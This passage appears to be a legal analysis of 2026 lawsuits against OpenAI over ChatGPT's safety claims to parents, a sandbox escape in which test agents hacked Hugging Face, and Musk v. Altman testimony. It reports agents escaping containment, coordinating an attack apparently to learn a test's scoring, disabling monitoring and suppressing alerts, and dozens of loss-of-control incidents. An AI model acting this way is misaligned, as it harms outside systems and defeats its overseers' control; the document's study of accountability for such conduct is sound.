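| ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing | Hurried releases with too little testing | Well, if OpenAI described the tests. "Adequate" alone is arguable |
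| The app suits users from the age of 12 or 13 | Harmful conversations with minors | Well, against the criteria for the rating |
| OpenAI would give safety research a larger share of its computing power | It allegedly never did | Well, from internal records, though few users may have cared |

The testing claim looks the most promising for the states. Parents can't test a chatbot themselves, so they rely on what the company tells them, and the company should have dated records of its testing. The computing-power pledge would probably be easier to disprove, but a state would struggle to show that a family chose ChatGPT because of how OpenAI allocated its computing power. The pledge was also a promise about the future, so breaking it wouldn't prove that it was false when OpenAI made it.

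The states also allege that OpenAI hid how it designed the product. Arizona accuses the company of concealing features meant to draw in users, including minors, by simulating human compassion, according to KJZZ's *Mayes sues OpenAI, says chatbot exposes Arizona kids to serious harms* (2026). Arizona could make this argument without identifying a false statement, but it would have to prove that OpenAI knew the friendly manner could be harmful, for example by making a user's delusions worse, and that people would have used ChatGPT differently if they had known. Evidence about sycophancy would be central to proving this.

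The October suits also cover rogue agents. Bird had led the coalition of 15 states that demanded answers from OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). Ten weeks later, Iowa's petition included a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents. A separate count makes sense because most people choose a chatbot without thinking about how its maker tests unreleased models, so the attack fits awkwardly into a claim that OpenAI misled ChatGPT's users. It fits better into the states' public nuisance claims. Idaho even alleged "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse", which will get more attention from reporters than from a judge deciding what parents were told.

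### What the states want and how OpenAI replied

The states are asking for penalties, damages and court orders changing how ChatGPT works, especially for young users. They also want the profits OpenAI made from young users who were harmed, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). Mint reported that some states want the company to delete data it allegedly collected unlawfully from minors.

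A much more far-reaching demand would bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*, and Geo News attribute this demand to the states generally. TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns* attributes it to Arkansas, along with a request to restrict advanced testing until OpenAI adds safeguards.

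Stopping a line of research would be a strange remedy for deception, since it wouldn't make the company's past claims true. If a company misleads parents about a chatbot, a court would more naturally order it to correct the claims, pay penalties and perhaps fix the chatbot. The request has a better basis in public nuisance law, under which a court can order someone to remove a danger. But a judge would still have to decide what counts as a self-improving model and what would show that it was aligned, and researchers have no agreed test for alignment.

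The attorneys general have said openly why they are asking courts for this. Kris Kobach of Kansas complained that Congress had received more than 150 bills on the subject and that most hadn't even had a committee vote, according to HPPR's *Kansas attorney general and others move to sue OpenAI in state courts* (2026). He called waiting for federal action "foolish". Suing instead of waiting may be good politics and even good policy, but giving this reason makes it easier for OpenAI to argue that the states are using a law about honest selling to regulate AI research.

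OpenAI's public reply was mostly about its safeguards. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that the company pointed to protections for teenagers against content on self-harm, violence and eating disorders, and to reminders to take breaks. The company said ChatGPT is for people aged 13 and over, and that those under 18 need a parent's permission. It added that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and that nearly nine in ten of those who use it do so for learning, information or productivity. A spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said OpenAI wanted to work with states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". The company also said of the agents that it was reviewing misaligned models and had found nothing close to the July incident.

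These facts are relevant, but they don't rebut the deception claim. Average use can be 15 minutes even if a small group of teenagers talk to the chatbot for hours, and the states are worried about that group. OpenAI asked families to follow a rule that under-18s need permission, but the states want to know whether it checked that they had it.

The timing of the allegations may help OpenAI. In August it introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections around suicide and sexual conversations, and the Associated Press noted that all of the states' allegations may date from before then. OpenAI could still be penalized for earlier statements, but the new safeguards weaken the case for ordering further changes. The states doubt that the new version is safer. Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, reported in October that some of the new protections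 didn't work as intended. If that is right, OpenAI's claims about them could also become evidence of deception.

Texas then sued OpenAI and Altman under its own consumer law on 23 October, as Brewer reported in *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* (2026). ABC 10 News San Diego's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) covers the California case that came in November.

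### How far the case against Meta carries over

Bernard and Hendrix think the states are reusing the legal strategy they developed against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. "Instagram says their content is safe for kids. It's not," Bird said of her earlier suit in the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Announces Lawsuit Against Meta for Harming Iowa Children*, adding that Meta knew of the harm and kept it from parents. The October suits repeat these accusations of false assurance and concealment, as well as the complaints about designing a product to keep children engaged and collecting their data without proper consent.

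The approach succeeded in August 2026, when Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement and stronger child-safety measures. The deal ended a trial over teenage social media addiction and, Levy reported, settled claims by nearly every state. It explains why attorneys general expect these cases to produce results. But because the case ended in a settlement, the states got no ruling on deception that they could cite against OpenAI.

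In March, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google, the owner of YouTube, had been negligent in designing their apps. The verdict came in a private suit by a young woman who said that social media had damaged her mental health. The jury awarded her $6 million, of which Meta owes $4.2 million and Google owes the rest. Both companies have appealed. The negligence finding doesn't establish that either company misled anyone.

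OpenAI would find it harder than Meta to defend itself with Section 230, a federal law that generally protects online services from liability for what their users post. ChatGPT writes its own answers, so OpenAI would have trouble arguing that someone else was responsible for them. The Los Angeles plaintiff avoided Section 230 by challenging the design of the apps, though Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, called the line between design and users' content illusory. The law is also a poor defense for chatbot companies and social networks against claims that their own advertising was deceptive.

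In other respects, the OpenAI cases are harder than those against Meta. States suing Meta could use the company's own research on teenagers, some of which a former employee, Frances Haugen, had leaked in 2021. The states suing OpenAI cite whistleblowers and the company's admissions about its agents, but most of what its staff knew about ChatGPT and children is not yet public. OpenAI also replaces its models often, so a state has to match each claim to the version that was running when OpenAI made the claim. A terrible conversation with a model from 2024, for example, doesn't prove that a statement from 2026 was false.

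Bird quoted Altman as telling Politico that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in exchange for the technology's benefits. She meant the quote as evidence of indifference. OpenAI's lawyers could use it to argue that the company has been frank about the risks, though a parent setting up a child's account is unlikely to have read the remark.

### What the Federal Trade Commission can add

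The FTC enforces a federal ban on deceptive practices, using the same three-part test. It also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. In 2024 it acted against DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", alleging that the company had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay settled for $193,000. Under the same rule, a developer would have to test its model before advertising it as safe, and couldn't defend the claim with tests run after it was sued.

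The Federal Trade Commission usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement unless the statement also broke a specific rule, and in 2021 the Supreme Court took away its quickest way of getting refunds for consumers. It usually seeks an order governing the company's future conduct, with heavy fines for breaking it. State attorneys general can often seek penalties without first getting such an order.

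In September 2025, the FTC opened an inquiry into how chatbots affect children, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. On 30 September 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was conducting an industry-wide probe of AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. An investigation isn't an accusation, and confirming one doesn't show what any company did. The states have concentrated on OpenAI, so it is hard to tell whether the company's claims were unusually misleading or just drew more legal attention. The FTC's broader probe could help answer that question if the agency puts the same questions to several developers and compares their answers.

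### Promising less

Deception law penalizes a company when what it said about safety was untrue. A company can avoid this by becoming safer or by saying less, and saying less is cheaper. A lawyer who reads the October complaints might well advise a developer to replace "every model is tested before release" with "we care deeply about safety", which would leave outsiders with one less promise to check. Deception law can therefore discourage companies from publishing the detail that the scorecards reward, because each detail is a possible liability.

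There are limits to how far a company can retreat from making safety claims. Schools and parents want assurances, and a developer that offers none may lose them to a competitor. SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework. Silence can itself be deceptive when a company knows of a serious risk and its other statements suggest that there isn't one. Some laws don't depend on statements at all. Iowa forbids unfair practices, which it defines as those causing substantial and unavoidable injury that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Nebraska is suing partly under its Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act, according to The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*. These claims are harder to avoid by changing public statements, but they raise the questions about harm that a deception claim lets a state avoid.

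A state can win a deception claim without proving that a model is unsafe. A company that advertises four weeks of outside testing and does two has misled people, even if its model is the safest on the market. If an Iowa judge finds that OpenAI exaggerated its testing, that will be a finding about the company's honesty. To determine whether ChatGPT harmed the teenagers who used it, or harmed more of them than a rival's chatbot would have, the court would need evidence that a deception claim doesn't require Iowa to produce.

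## Company incident reports and California's case against OpenAI

California's case against OpenAI also rests partly on deception, but it began with an accident in the company's own test environment. Outsiders can test a chatbot themselves, but they learn about a failed experiment mainly from the company that ran it. The company's incident report is often the first detailed evidence of what went wrong, and sometimes the only evidence. OpenAI published several such reports after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and the state's lawyers have used some of them against the company.

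### From the attack to the lawsuit

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its GPT-5.6 Sol model and an unreleased successor with ExploitGym, according to Benzinga's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI Over 'Rogue AI' Hack* (2026). OpenAI meant to confine the agents running these models to a sandbox, a test environment cut off from the internet, but hundreds of them got online and broke into Hugging Face, where they accessed internal datasets and credentials. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July.

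Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to OpenAI's timeline, the company concluded on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its agents had probably carried it out. The next day it announced an "unprecedented cyber incident", the Associated Press reported.

In August, Iowa's attorney general and 14 other attorneys general sent OpenAI the letter demanding answers, and Alabama's attorney general followed with a subpoena. On 26 August OpenAI published its technical report. Two nonprofits published their own reports the same day: METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control. In September Bonta announced a formal investigation, and Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry, according to Axios's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026).

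On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for reporting such incidents and promised to lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. Later that month, it also disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites run by the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

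Bonta's office served its subpoena around the end of September; the Los Angeles Times dates it to September, other outlets to October. The subpoena was part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving OpenAI's models, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), so the inquiry went well beyond Hugging Face. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Reuters called this the first state suit over the cyberattacks, although Iowa's October petition against OpenAI had already included a count on the testing of agents.

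Little has happened in public since. Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* reports that Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter the following Sunday. No answer from OpenAI and no ruling had become public by early December, which isn't surprising because a defendant in a California court has 30 days after service to respond and often gets longer.

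### Three accounts of one attack

OpenAI knows the most about the attack because it has the logs, the test design and the staff who ran the test. METR and Redwood investigated from outside, but they must have relied heavily on OpenAI's records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR could hardly have counted the messages without OpenAI's help, and an invited investigator can't compel a company to hand over records. METR's figures are still credible because they embarrass OpenAI, which made the investigation possible.

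California had the least access to information. Its lawyers object that OpenAI gave them little beyond what it had already published, so much of their complaint presumably draws on public reports and the company's briefings to them.

No one seriously disputes that the agents ran on OpenAI's models, that hundreds of them acted together, or that the attack lasted about two and a half days. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later.

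OpenAI and California disagree most sharply over whether the company should have foreseen the attack. OpenAI called it unprecedented and said its agents had found and used a previously unknown flaw. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told CBS News in August that the attack had felt "very weird and unprecedented" to his company as well. The California Attorney General's Office calls it "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

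These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the first accident of its kind can still be foreseeable. Nobody could have named the particular flaw in advance, but OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit flaws, so it had reason to plan for the possibility that they would use one to reach a system outside the test. Courts considering foreseeability usually ask about the general kind of harm, not the exact way it came about, which helps the state. METR's conclusion that the agents seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked also helps the state, because researchers had known for years that models trained to score well will look for shortcuts.

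The state alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's computers. That wording could mean either that somebody saw the signs and carried on or that OpenAI's monitoring failed to detect them.

The public evidence so far fits "missed" better. The state cites a June incident in which an OpenAI agent hacked into an Australian government health statistics portal, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026). That was a month before the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI may not have known about it by then, because the complaint lists break-ins at foreign health databases among the incidents that OpenAI and others identified only after July. If so, OpenAI didn't ignore a warning, but it had failed to notice its own agents inside a government system. METR's count of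 70,000 messages and files also suggests weak monitoring, because that many would be hard to overlook if anyone was watching. Proving that someone at OpenAI saw the signs and carried on would probably take internal messages or testimony.

### What the count of 80 means

The best-known number in the case is the more than 80 loss-of-control incidents that OpenAI allegedly reported to Bonta's office. In a loss-of-control incident, an agent acts outside the limits its developer set and the developer doesn't stop it in time. This could be a break-in at a hospital or a visit to a website that was off limits in a test.

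The figure of 80 incidents has come to sound more alarming as others have repeated it. Bonta said in his press statement that the Hugging Face attack was "only one of 80 known incidents". The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) quotes his office as calling it one of at least 80 "cyber incidents". Grande (2026), in *Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing*, wrote of the Hugging Face hack and at least 80 *other* cyber incidents. Someone who read only that last version could easily imagine 80 more attacks like the one in July. Myrow reports that OpenAI says it has found no other incident as severe. The state points to the Australian portal in reply.

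In the complaint's introduction, the state also paraphrases OpenAI instead of quoting it. The company's public term is "misaligned model activity", which is broader and milder than losing control. The number alone doesn't show what OpenAI counted, over what period, or how many of the 80 cases affected anyone outside the company. It also has no denominator, so readers can't tell whether there were 80 failures in, say, a thousand test runs, which would be an appalling rate, or in ten million.

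The total also depends on how thoroughly OpenAI searched its models' past activity, which it had been reviewing since the summer. A rival with a lower count might have searched less. The true number for OpenAI could also be higher than the total, and Bonta says the known attacks may be "the tip of the iceberg".

The most useful detail about the 80 cases would be when OpenAI noticed each one. If its staff caught most of them within minutes, before the agents could do anything serious, the company could argue that its monitoring mostly worked. Finding them months later in old logs would seriously undermine its claim of constant oversight. OpenAI should have the dates, and the state could demand them in discovery.

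### The unfair competition claim

AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) puts the complaint at 31 pages. It makes two claims against the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. One is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which despite its name covers any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice. The other is public nuisance. The same facts support the two claims to different degrees:

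| Evidence | Claim it mainly supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's assurances about strict control and constant oversight | Unfair competition | Whether the wording was definite enough to mislead |
| Signs before the attack that agents had escaped | Both | Whether anyone at OpenAI saw them |
| Break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere | Both | How many Californians they affected |
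| More than 80 losses of control in testing | Public nuisance | How serious they were and when OpenAI noticed |
| OpenAI's autumn reports on failures of monitoring | Public nuisance | What OpenAI knew in July |

To prove that a practice was fraudulent under this law, the state only has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public. The complaint describes assurances of robust monitoring, test environments strong enough to hold the models, and strict control with constant oversight. "Constant oversight" is much more definite than "robust," which is close to puffery. If OpenAI learned from the victim, days later, that it had lost control, its oversight of that test wasn't constant in any ordinary sense. This looks like the state's clearest example of a promise that the facts may contradict. A court will still want to read OpenAI's original statements in context, since the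 company may have promised constant oversight of only some kinds of tests.

The state also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. If true, that would be strong evidence, because a company can hardly call its own rules unreasonable. But the public hasn't seen those policies, so it can't compare OpenAI's conduct with them.

The state also objects to the break-ins themselves, accusing OpenAI of allowing agents to access other people's systems without authorization, according to IBTimes UK. If the state relies on computer-crime laws for this claim, it will face a difficulty, because those laws generally punish people who break in knowingly or intentionally. OpenAI has said that its agents took dangerous actions "that no human directed", which is a frightening admission from an AI company but may also be a good legal defense.

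The state makes no separate claim under SB 53, the California law that requires companies to follow their safety frameworks, and the Reuters and Associated Press reports on the filing don't mention the law. SB 53 could still matter in the case, because violating it might count as an unlawful business practice.

The possible penalties are small by industry standards. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 in total. A court could reach a much larger figure by counting each misled customer, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged practices. But the state's request for a court order is the demand most likely to change how OpenAI works. *California sues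 OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Engadget, 2026) reports that the order would force the company to put monitoring systems and secure testing environments in place.

### The public nuisance claim

Public nuisance is an old legal idea that covers harms such as blocked roads and foul air. In California, a public nuisance must be a substantial and unreasonable interference that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone who depends on a networked computer. Legal Reader's *California Files New Lawsuit Against OpenAI After Hugging Face Hack* quotes a warning in the suit about power grids, emergency infrastructure, hospital systems and financial institutions.

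California courts have stretched public nuisance law before. In 2017 an appeals court upheld a ruling that three companies had created a public nuisance by promoting lead paint for homes while knowing how dangerous it was. That decision depended on what the companies knew, which helps to explain why Bonta stresses that OpenAI tested models it "knew to be dangerous". Other courts have been more cautious. In 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a nuisance verdict against the drugmaker Johnson & Johnson, partly because it didn't want nuisance law to replace the law on defective products.

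OpenAI's case is arguably closer to a traditional nuisance than the paint and drug cases are. The companies in those cases sold products that other people used, whereas OpenAI was running an experiment on its own systems that spread beyond them, much as fumes might escape from a factory.

The state's harder task will be to show harm to the public at large. The known victims are particular organizations, and some of the most prominent are outside California. Hugging Face is based in New York, and the health portal belongs to an Australian government. A company can sue for its own losses from a break-in, but public nuisance requires an injury to the wider community. According to Reuters, the state alleges that OpenAI disrupted local organizations and services. It will need to identify them or persuade a judge that the risk of a future attack is serious enough by itself.

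A judge would also weigh that harm against the social value of what OpenAI was doing. Bonta alleges that the company deliberately omits or removes its models' safeguards while experimenting with them. This is partly good practice, because a model that refuses to hack anything will look harmless in a test of hacking ability. Developers have to test a model without the refusals to learn what it could do, and society benefits when they find out before the release. The important question is whether OpenAI made up for the missing safeguards with stronger containment and closer supervision. IBTimes UK reports the state's argument that the potential harm outweighs the social value of "unsafe testing". OpenAI will probably want the court to weigh the value of testing in general, which is much greater. It would be fairer to compare the test as OpenAI ran it with the same test in a more secure environment,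 which would mainly have added some expense and delay.

### The dispute over cooperation

The state accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. OpenAI answered the subpoenas with blog posts and redacted messages. Bonta's office also wanted details about all known incidents, and says OpenAI refused to provide them.

OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it briefed Bonta's office several times, according to Myrow. In the statement Smalley quotes, the company called its response to the attack "extensive and transparent". It cited a detailed technical report, an independent report it commissioned and published, notices to the organizations affected, stronger safeguards, and the new framework for disclosing incidents.

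Both descriptions could be accurate. A company can publish a great deal and still withhold what an investigator asks for, because it chooses what its reports cover. Bonta's office could read the blog posts without a subpoena, but it wanted a full account of the 80 cases, which nothing on OpenAI's list provides.

OpenAI may also have had legitimate reasons for sending so little. Lawyers for the two sides usually negotiate what a subpoena covers, and seven weeks isn't long for that. Some of the redactions may protect the victims, since a full description of a break-in could help someone repeat it. An outsider would need the subpoenas, OpenAI's responses and the letters between the lawyers to judge who behaved unreasonably.

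Suing gives the state another way to get the records. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery could produce a fuller account of what happened, and that a judge could order better monitoring. Myrow adds that the public may never see that account if the case settles before trial.

OpenAI's complaint that the suit singles it out doesn't deny any of the allegations. Prosecutors and attorneys general can largely choose whom they sue, and a company rarely avoids liability by showing that others did the same. The complaint is stronger as a policy argument, since an order binding one developer doesn't restrict its competitors, and other developers have reported escapes of their own. Singh, in *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are both investigating numerous cases in which their agents hacked into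 commercial and government systems.

The argument could even backfire. OpenAI says every major AI lab has identified this challenge. If they did so before July, OpenAI will struggle to argue that it couldn't have foreseen what its agents did. Its lawyers will presumably try to show that the industry recognized the danger only afterwards.

### The risks of reporting and of keeping quiet

OpenAI's disclosures have quickly become evidence against it. In its August subpoena, the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) defined the "July 2026 Intrusion" partly as the events OpenAI had described in a blog post. According to the Associated Press, Bonta cites an early October report in which OpenAI said that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. He also cites a research paper, published a month later, in which the company found that models become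 harder to supervise as they grow more capable.

In August, OpenAI called the attack evidence of what capable agents can do "without proper safeguards". The company meant this as a warning to others, but a plaintiff's lawyer would use it to argue that the missing safeguards were OpenAI's own.

The rules of evidence make it easy to use a company's incident reports as evidence against the company. Courts generally exclude secondhand statements, but they let a plaintiff use a defendant's own words against it. California law excludes evidence of repairs made after an accident when a plaintiff offers it to prove fault, so that fear of a lawsuit doesn't discourage repairs. That protection doesn't generally cover a report explaining what went wrong. So if OpenAI tightened its test environment, a plaintiff couldn't use the change itself to prove fault, but could generally use a candid explanation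 of why the old environment failed.

The autumn reports support Bonta's argument that the danger continues and that a judge should step in. But OpenAI wrote them after the attack, so they don't show what it knew in July, and a court could reasonably ask the state for older documents on that point.

A cautious lawyer would advise a company in this position to have its attorneys run the investigation, so that the analysis stays privileged, and to give officials only short, general descriptions, much like the redacted messages Bonta complains about. Suing a company over incidents it reported itself may therefore lead other developers to report less.

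But staying silent about an incident is also risky, because the victim may disclose it first, as Hugging Face did, or outside researchers may. Reuters notes that AI companies have often disclosed breakouts weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. If a company promised constant oversight and then hid a failure, the state could also allege a second deception, by omission. SB 53 requires developers to report certain critical safety incidents to the state. Bonta also treats missing information as a concern in itself, arguing that nobody knows the true extent of OpenAI's violations because of its "lack of transparency and misrepresentations".

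OpenAI has said it will err on the side of transparency even when an incident's significance is uncertain, so critics can now judge each late or incomplete report by that standard. If the company did refuse to describe most of the 80 cases to California's attorney general, that refusal is hard to reconcile with the framework it had published weeks earlier.

Aviation handles the problem by protecting some reports. American pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, and federal law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of damages suits. Regulators learn about many more near misses as a result. AI developers have no comparable protection, and there is a good case for giving them some, at least for incidents that hurt nobody and that a company reports promptly. The protection would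 have to be narrow, because a rule that kept every incident report out of court would let a company protect itself from a suit like California's by reporting the incident first, and would deprive the state of much of its evidence about the July attack.

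## Internal documents and sworn testimony in Musk v. Altman

Lawsuits can reveal emails, memos and private notes that their writers never expected outsiders to read, unlike incident reports, which contain what a company decided to tell the public. Musk v. Altman revealed many such documents. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI in 2015 and now controls a competitor, accused the company and its leaders of abandoning its charitable mission. At a trial in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026, former OpenAI insiders testified under oath about how the company had handled safety. Musk lost because he had sued too late, and the court never decided whether his accusations were true.

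### How private records reach the public

The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure limit discovery to material relevant to a claim or defense and worth the burden of producing it. A lawsuit's subject therefore largely determines what safety evidence it can uncover. Someone who sues over a misused donation can ask what executives told donors and directors, but would struggle to justify demanding every result from tests of a model's biological weapons risk.

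Depositions normally last at most seven hours. If a witness lives more than 100 miles from the courthouse, either side can usually play the recording at trial. The jury in Musk's case watched two former OpenAI directors on video. Lawyers choose which segments to play, but the other side can insist on adding parts that fairness requires.

Most of what the parties exchange stays private. For good cause, a judge can issue a protective order, which typically limits who may read confidential documents and stops the parties from using them outside the case. Outsiders usually first see a document when one side files it with the court. The transcript of Musk's own deposition became public this way in February 2026. In it, he compared ChatGPT unfavorably with his chatbot Grok on suicide. Excerpts from the private journal of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, also became public before the trial. Authors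 and newspapers suing OpenAI over copyright in New York then demanded the journal for their own case, and OpenAI called the request a "severe invasion of privacy", according to Law360.

In California's federal courts, a company that asks the judge to seal a filing needs "compelling reasons" if the document bears closely on the merits of the case. Protecting a trade secret can be one, but avoiding embarrassment can't. Judges sometimes close hearings too. Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who presided over Musk's case, suddenly closed a hearing two weeks before the trial without giving a reason, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge closes Musk-OpenAI hearing, signals possible split trial ahead* (2026).

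Attorney-client privilege keeps some documents out of discovery. It protects confidential communications in which a company seeks or receives legal advice, but it doesn't protect the facts in them. If an engineer emails the company's lawyer to ask whether it was legal to skip a safety test, the plaintiff can't get the email, but can ask the engineer in a deposition whether the company skipped the test.

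### What a jury may consider

Not every document produced in discovery reaches the jury. The Federal Rules of Evidence bar most hearsay, meaning secondhand statements that a party offers as proof of what they assert. If a researcher testifies that a colleague told her about a skipped safety test, the other side can't cross-examine the colleague, so the jury usually can't treat the remark as proof that anyone skipped the test. The jury may still hear the remark for another purpose, such as showing that the researcher had received a warning.

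A plaintiff can use an employee's statement as evidence against a company if the employee made it while working there and it concerned matters within their job. The company usually can't offer the same statement as proof in its own defense. The table shows how this would normally work in a case like Musk's.

| Evidence | If Musk offers it against OpenAI | If OpenAI offers it in its own defense |
|---|---|---|
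| A researcher's work email about a safety test | Usually allowed | Usually hearsay |
| Minutes that a safety panel routinely keeps | Usually allowed | Usually allowed, unless something makes them untrustworthy |
| A former employee's blog post, written after leaving | Usually hearsay | Usually hearsay |
| A safeguard that OpenAI added after an accident | Not allowed as proof of fault | Allowed if relevant |

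An alarmed email from a safety team is therefore easier to get before a jury than a reassuring one. The company can call the employee who wrote the reassuring email as a witness, but then the other side can cross-examine that person. People who read only the trial exhibits may get a worse impression of a company than they would from its complete files.

The last row reflects Rule 407, the federal counterpart of the California rule on repairs after an accident. Rule 407 also bars plaintiffs from using such measures to prove that a product was defective or needed a warning, but it allows them for other purposes. For example, if OpenAI tightened its rules for business partners after a botched release, and an OpenAI witness claimed that tighter rules had been impossible, the plaintiff could use the change to contradict that claim. Rule 407 will probably matter more in suits over deaths and cyberattacks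 than it did in Musk's, which was about money and control.

### Why a dispute over donations involved safety

Musk gave OpenAI's nonprofit about $38 million. He argued that his donations had created a charitable trust, an arrangement in which property may be used only for a particular charitable purpose. The judge had indicated a year earlier that the case would depend on whether Musk and OpenAI's founders ever made such a binding agreement, as Fortune (2025) reported. If they had, Musk still needed to prove that OpenAI, Sam Altman and Brockman breached it. He also claimed unjust enrichment, meaning that they had kept benefits they should in fairness give up, and he accused Microsoft of aiding the breach.

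Safety was relevant because of the purpose of Musk's donations. Musk and Altman both say they wanted OpenAI to benefit humanity by safely developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term for AI that surpasses humans at many tasks. If Musk gave his money for safe AI, neglecting safety to sell products faster could count as misusing it, even if nobody got hurt.

The connection to safety is fairly loose, though, because a company could test its models well or badly whether or not it had unlawfully turned a charity into a business. A verdict on the merits would have settled what OpenAI owed its donors, but not necessarily how safe its models were. California's attorney general, who enforces charitable trusts on the public's behalf, had declined to join Musk's suit in 2025.

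Musk also narrowed the case himself by dropping his fraud claims on the eve of the trial (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026, *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*). The jury therefore wouldn't have to decide whether Altman had deliberately lied to get the donations, although his honesty remained a major subject of the testimony.

Gonzalez Rogers split the trial into a liability phase and, if necessary, a remedies phase, and limited the jury to an advisory role, according to the Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial*. She could accept or reject the jury's verdict. The jurors' 17 pages of instructions covered only liability, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman week 3 analysis* (2026).

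### What the former insiders said

Rosie Campbell worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them. She testified that the company became less focused on research and more focused on products while she was there, according to Piedmont Exedra. OpenAI dissolved her team in 2024. It also disbanded its superalignment team, which worked on keeping AI in line with human values and under human control. Members of the teams could look for other jobs at OpenAI, but Campbell left because she saw none that would let her do the work she wanted.

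Campbell saw all of this happen, so she is a good witness to it. But the disbanding of two teams doesn't show how much safety work OpenAI kept doing elsewhere. To measure a decline, the court would have needed figures such as the number of safety staff and their share of the company's computing power over several years.

Reports differ on what Campbell said under cross-examination about the resources OpenAI needed. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* (TechCrunch, 2026) reports that she acknowledged OpenAI would probably need significant funding to build AGI. Piedmont Exedra reports her saying that the company needed huge computing power for commercial products, but that it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". She may well have said both, since building AGI and benefiting humanity are different goals. OpenAI can use the first answer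 to justify its deals with Microsoft, and Musk can use the second to attack them. It is worth checking the transcript before relying on either report.

Campbell also conceded that OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, Musk's company, though she called this a "speculative opinion". She hadn't worked at xAI, so her opinion is weak evidence about that company. The concession still hurt Musk, because his own witness preferred the safety practices of the company he was suing.

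Two former directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, explained on video why OpenAI's board had fired Altman in November 2023. Toner said there was no single cause but "a pattern of behavior" relating to his honesty and his resistance to oversight, as Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*. McCauley said the directors had real doubts about whether they could trust what he told them, and described repeated crises that she blamed on his behavior.

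This is evidence about safety because the nonprofit's board was supposed to control the business. A board can't stop an unsafe release if the chief executive doesn't tell it about the risk. Both women knew firsthand what Altman had told them, but they also had a reason to defend their decision, since they lost their seats when he returned. A "pattern" is also harder to rebut than an accusation about a specific meeting.

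Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's cofounder and former chief scientist, confirmed that he had written a memo to the board in 2023 accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of pitting executives against one another. He wrote it before Musk sued, so he can't have written it to help the lawsuit. But he later signed a letter supporting Altman's return, saying he did so to keep the company from being destroyed. He was also critical of Musk, testifying that Musk's push for a controlling stake had felt aggressive.

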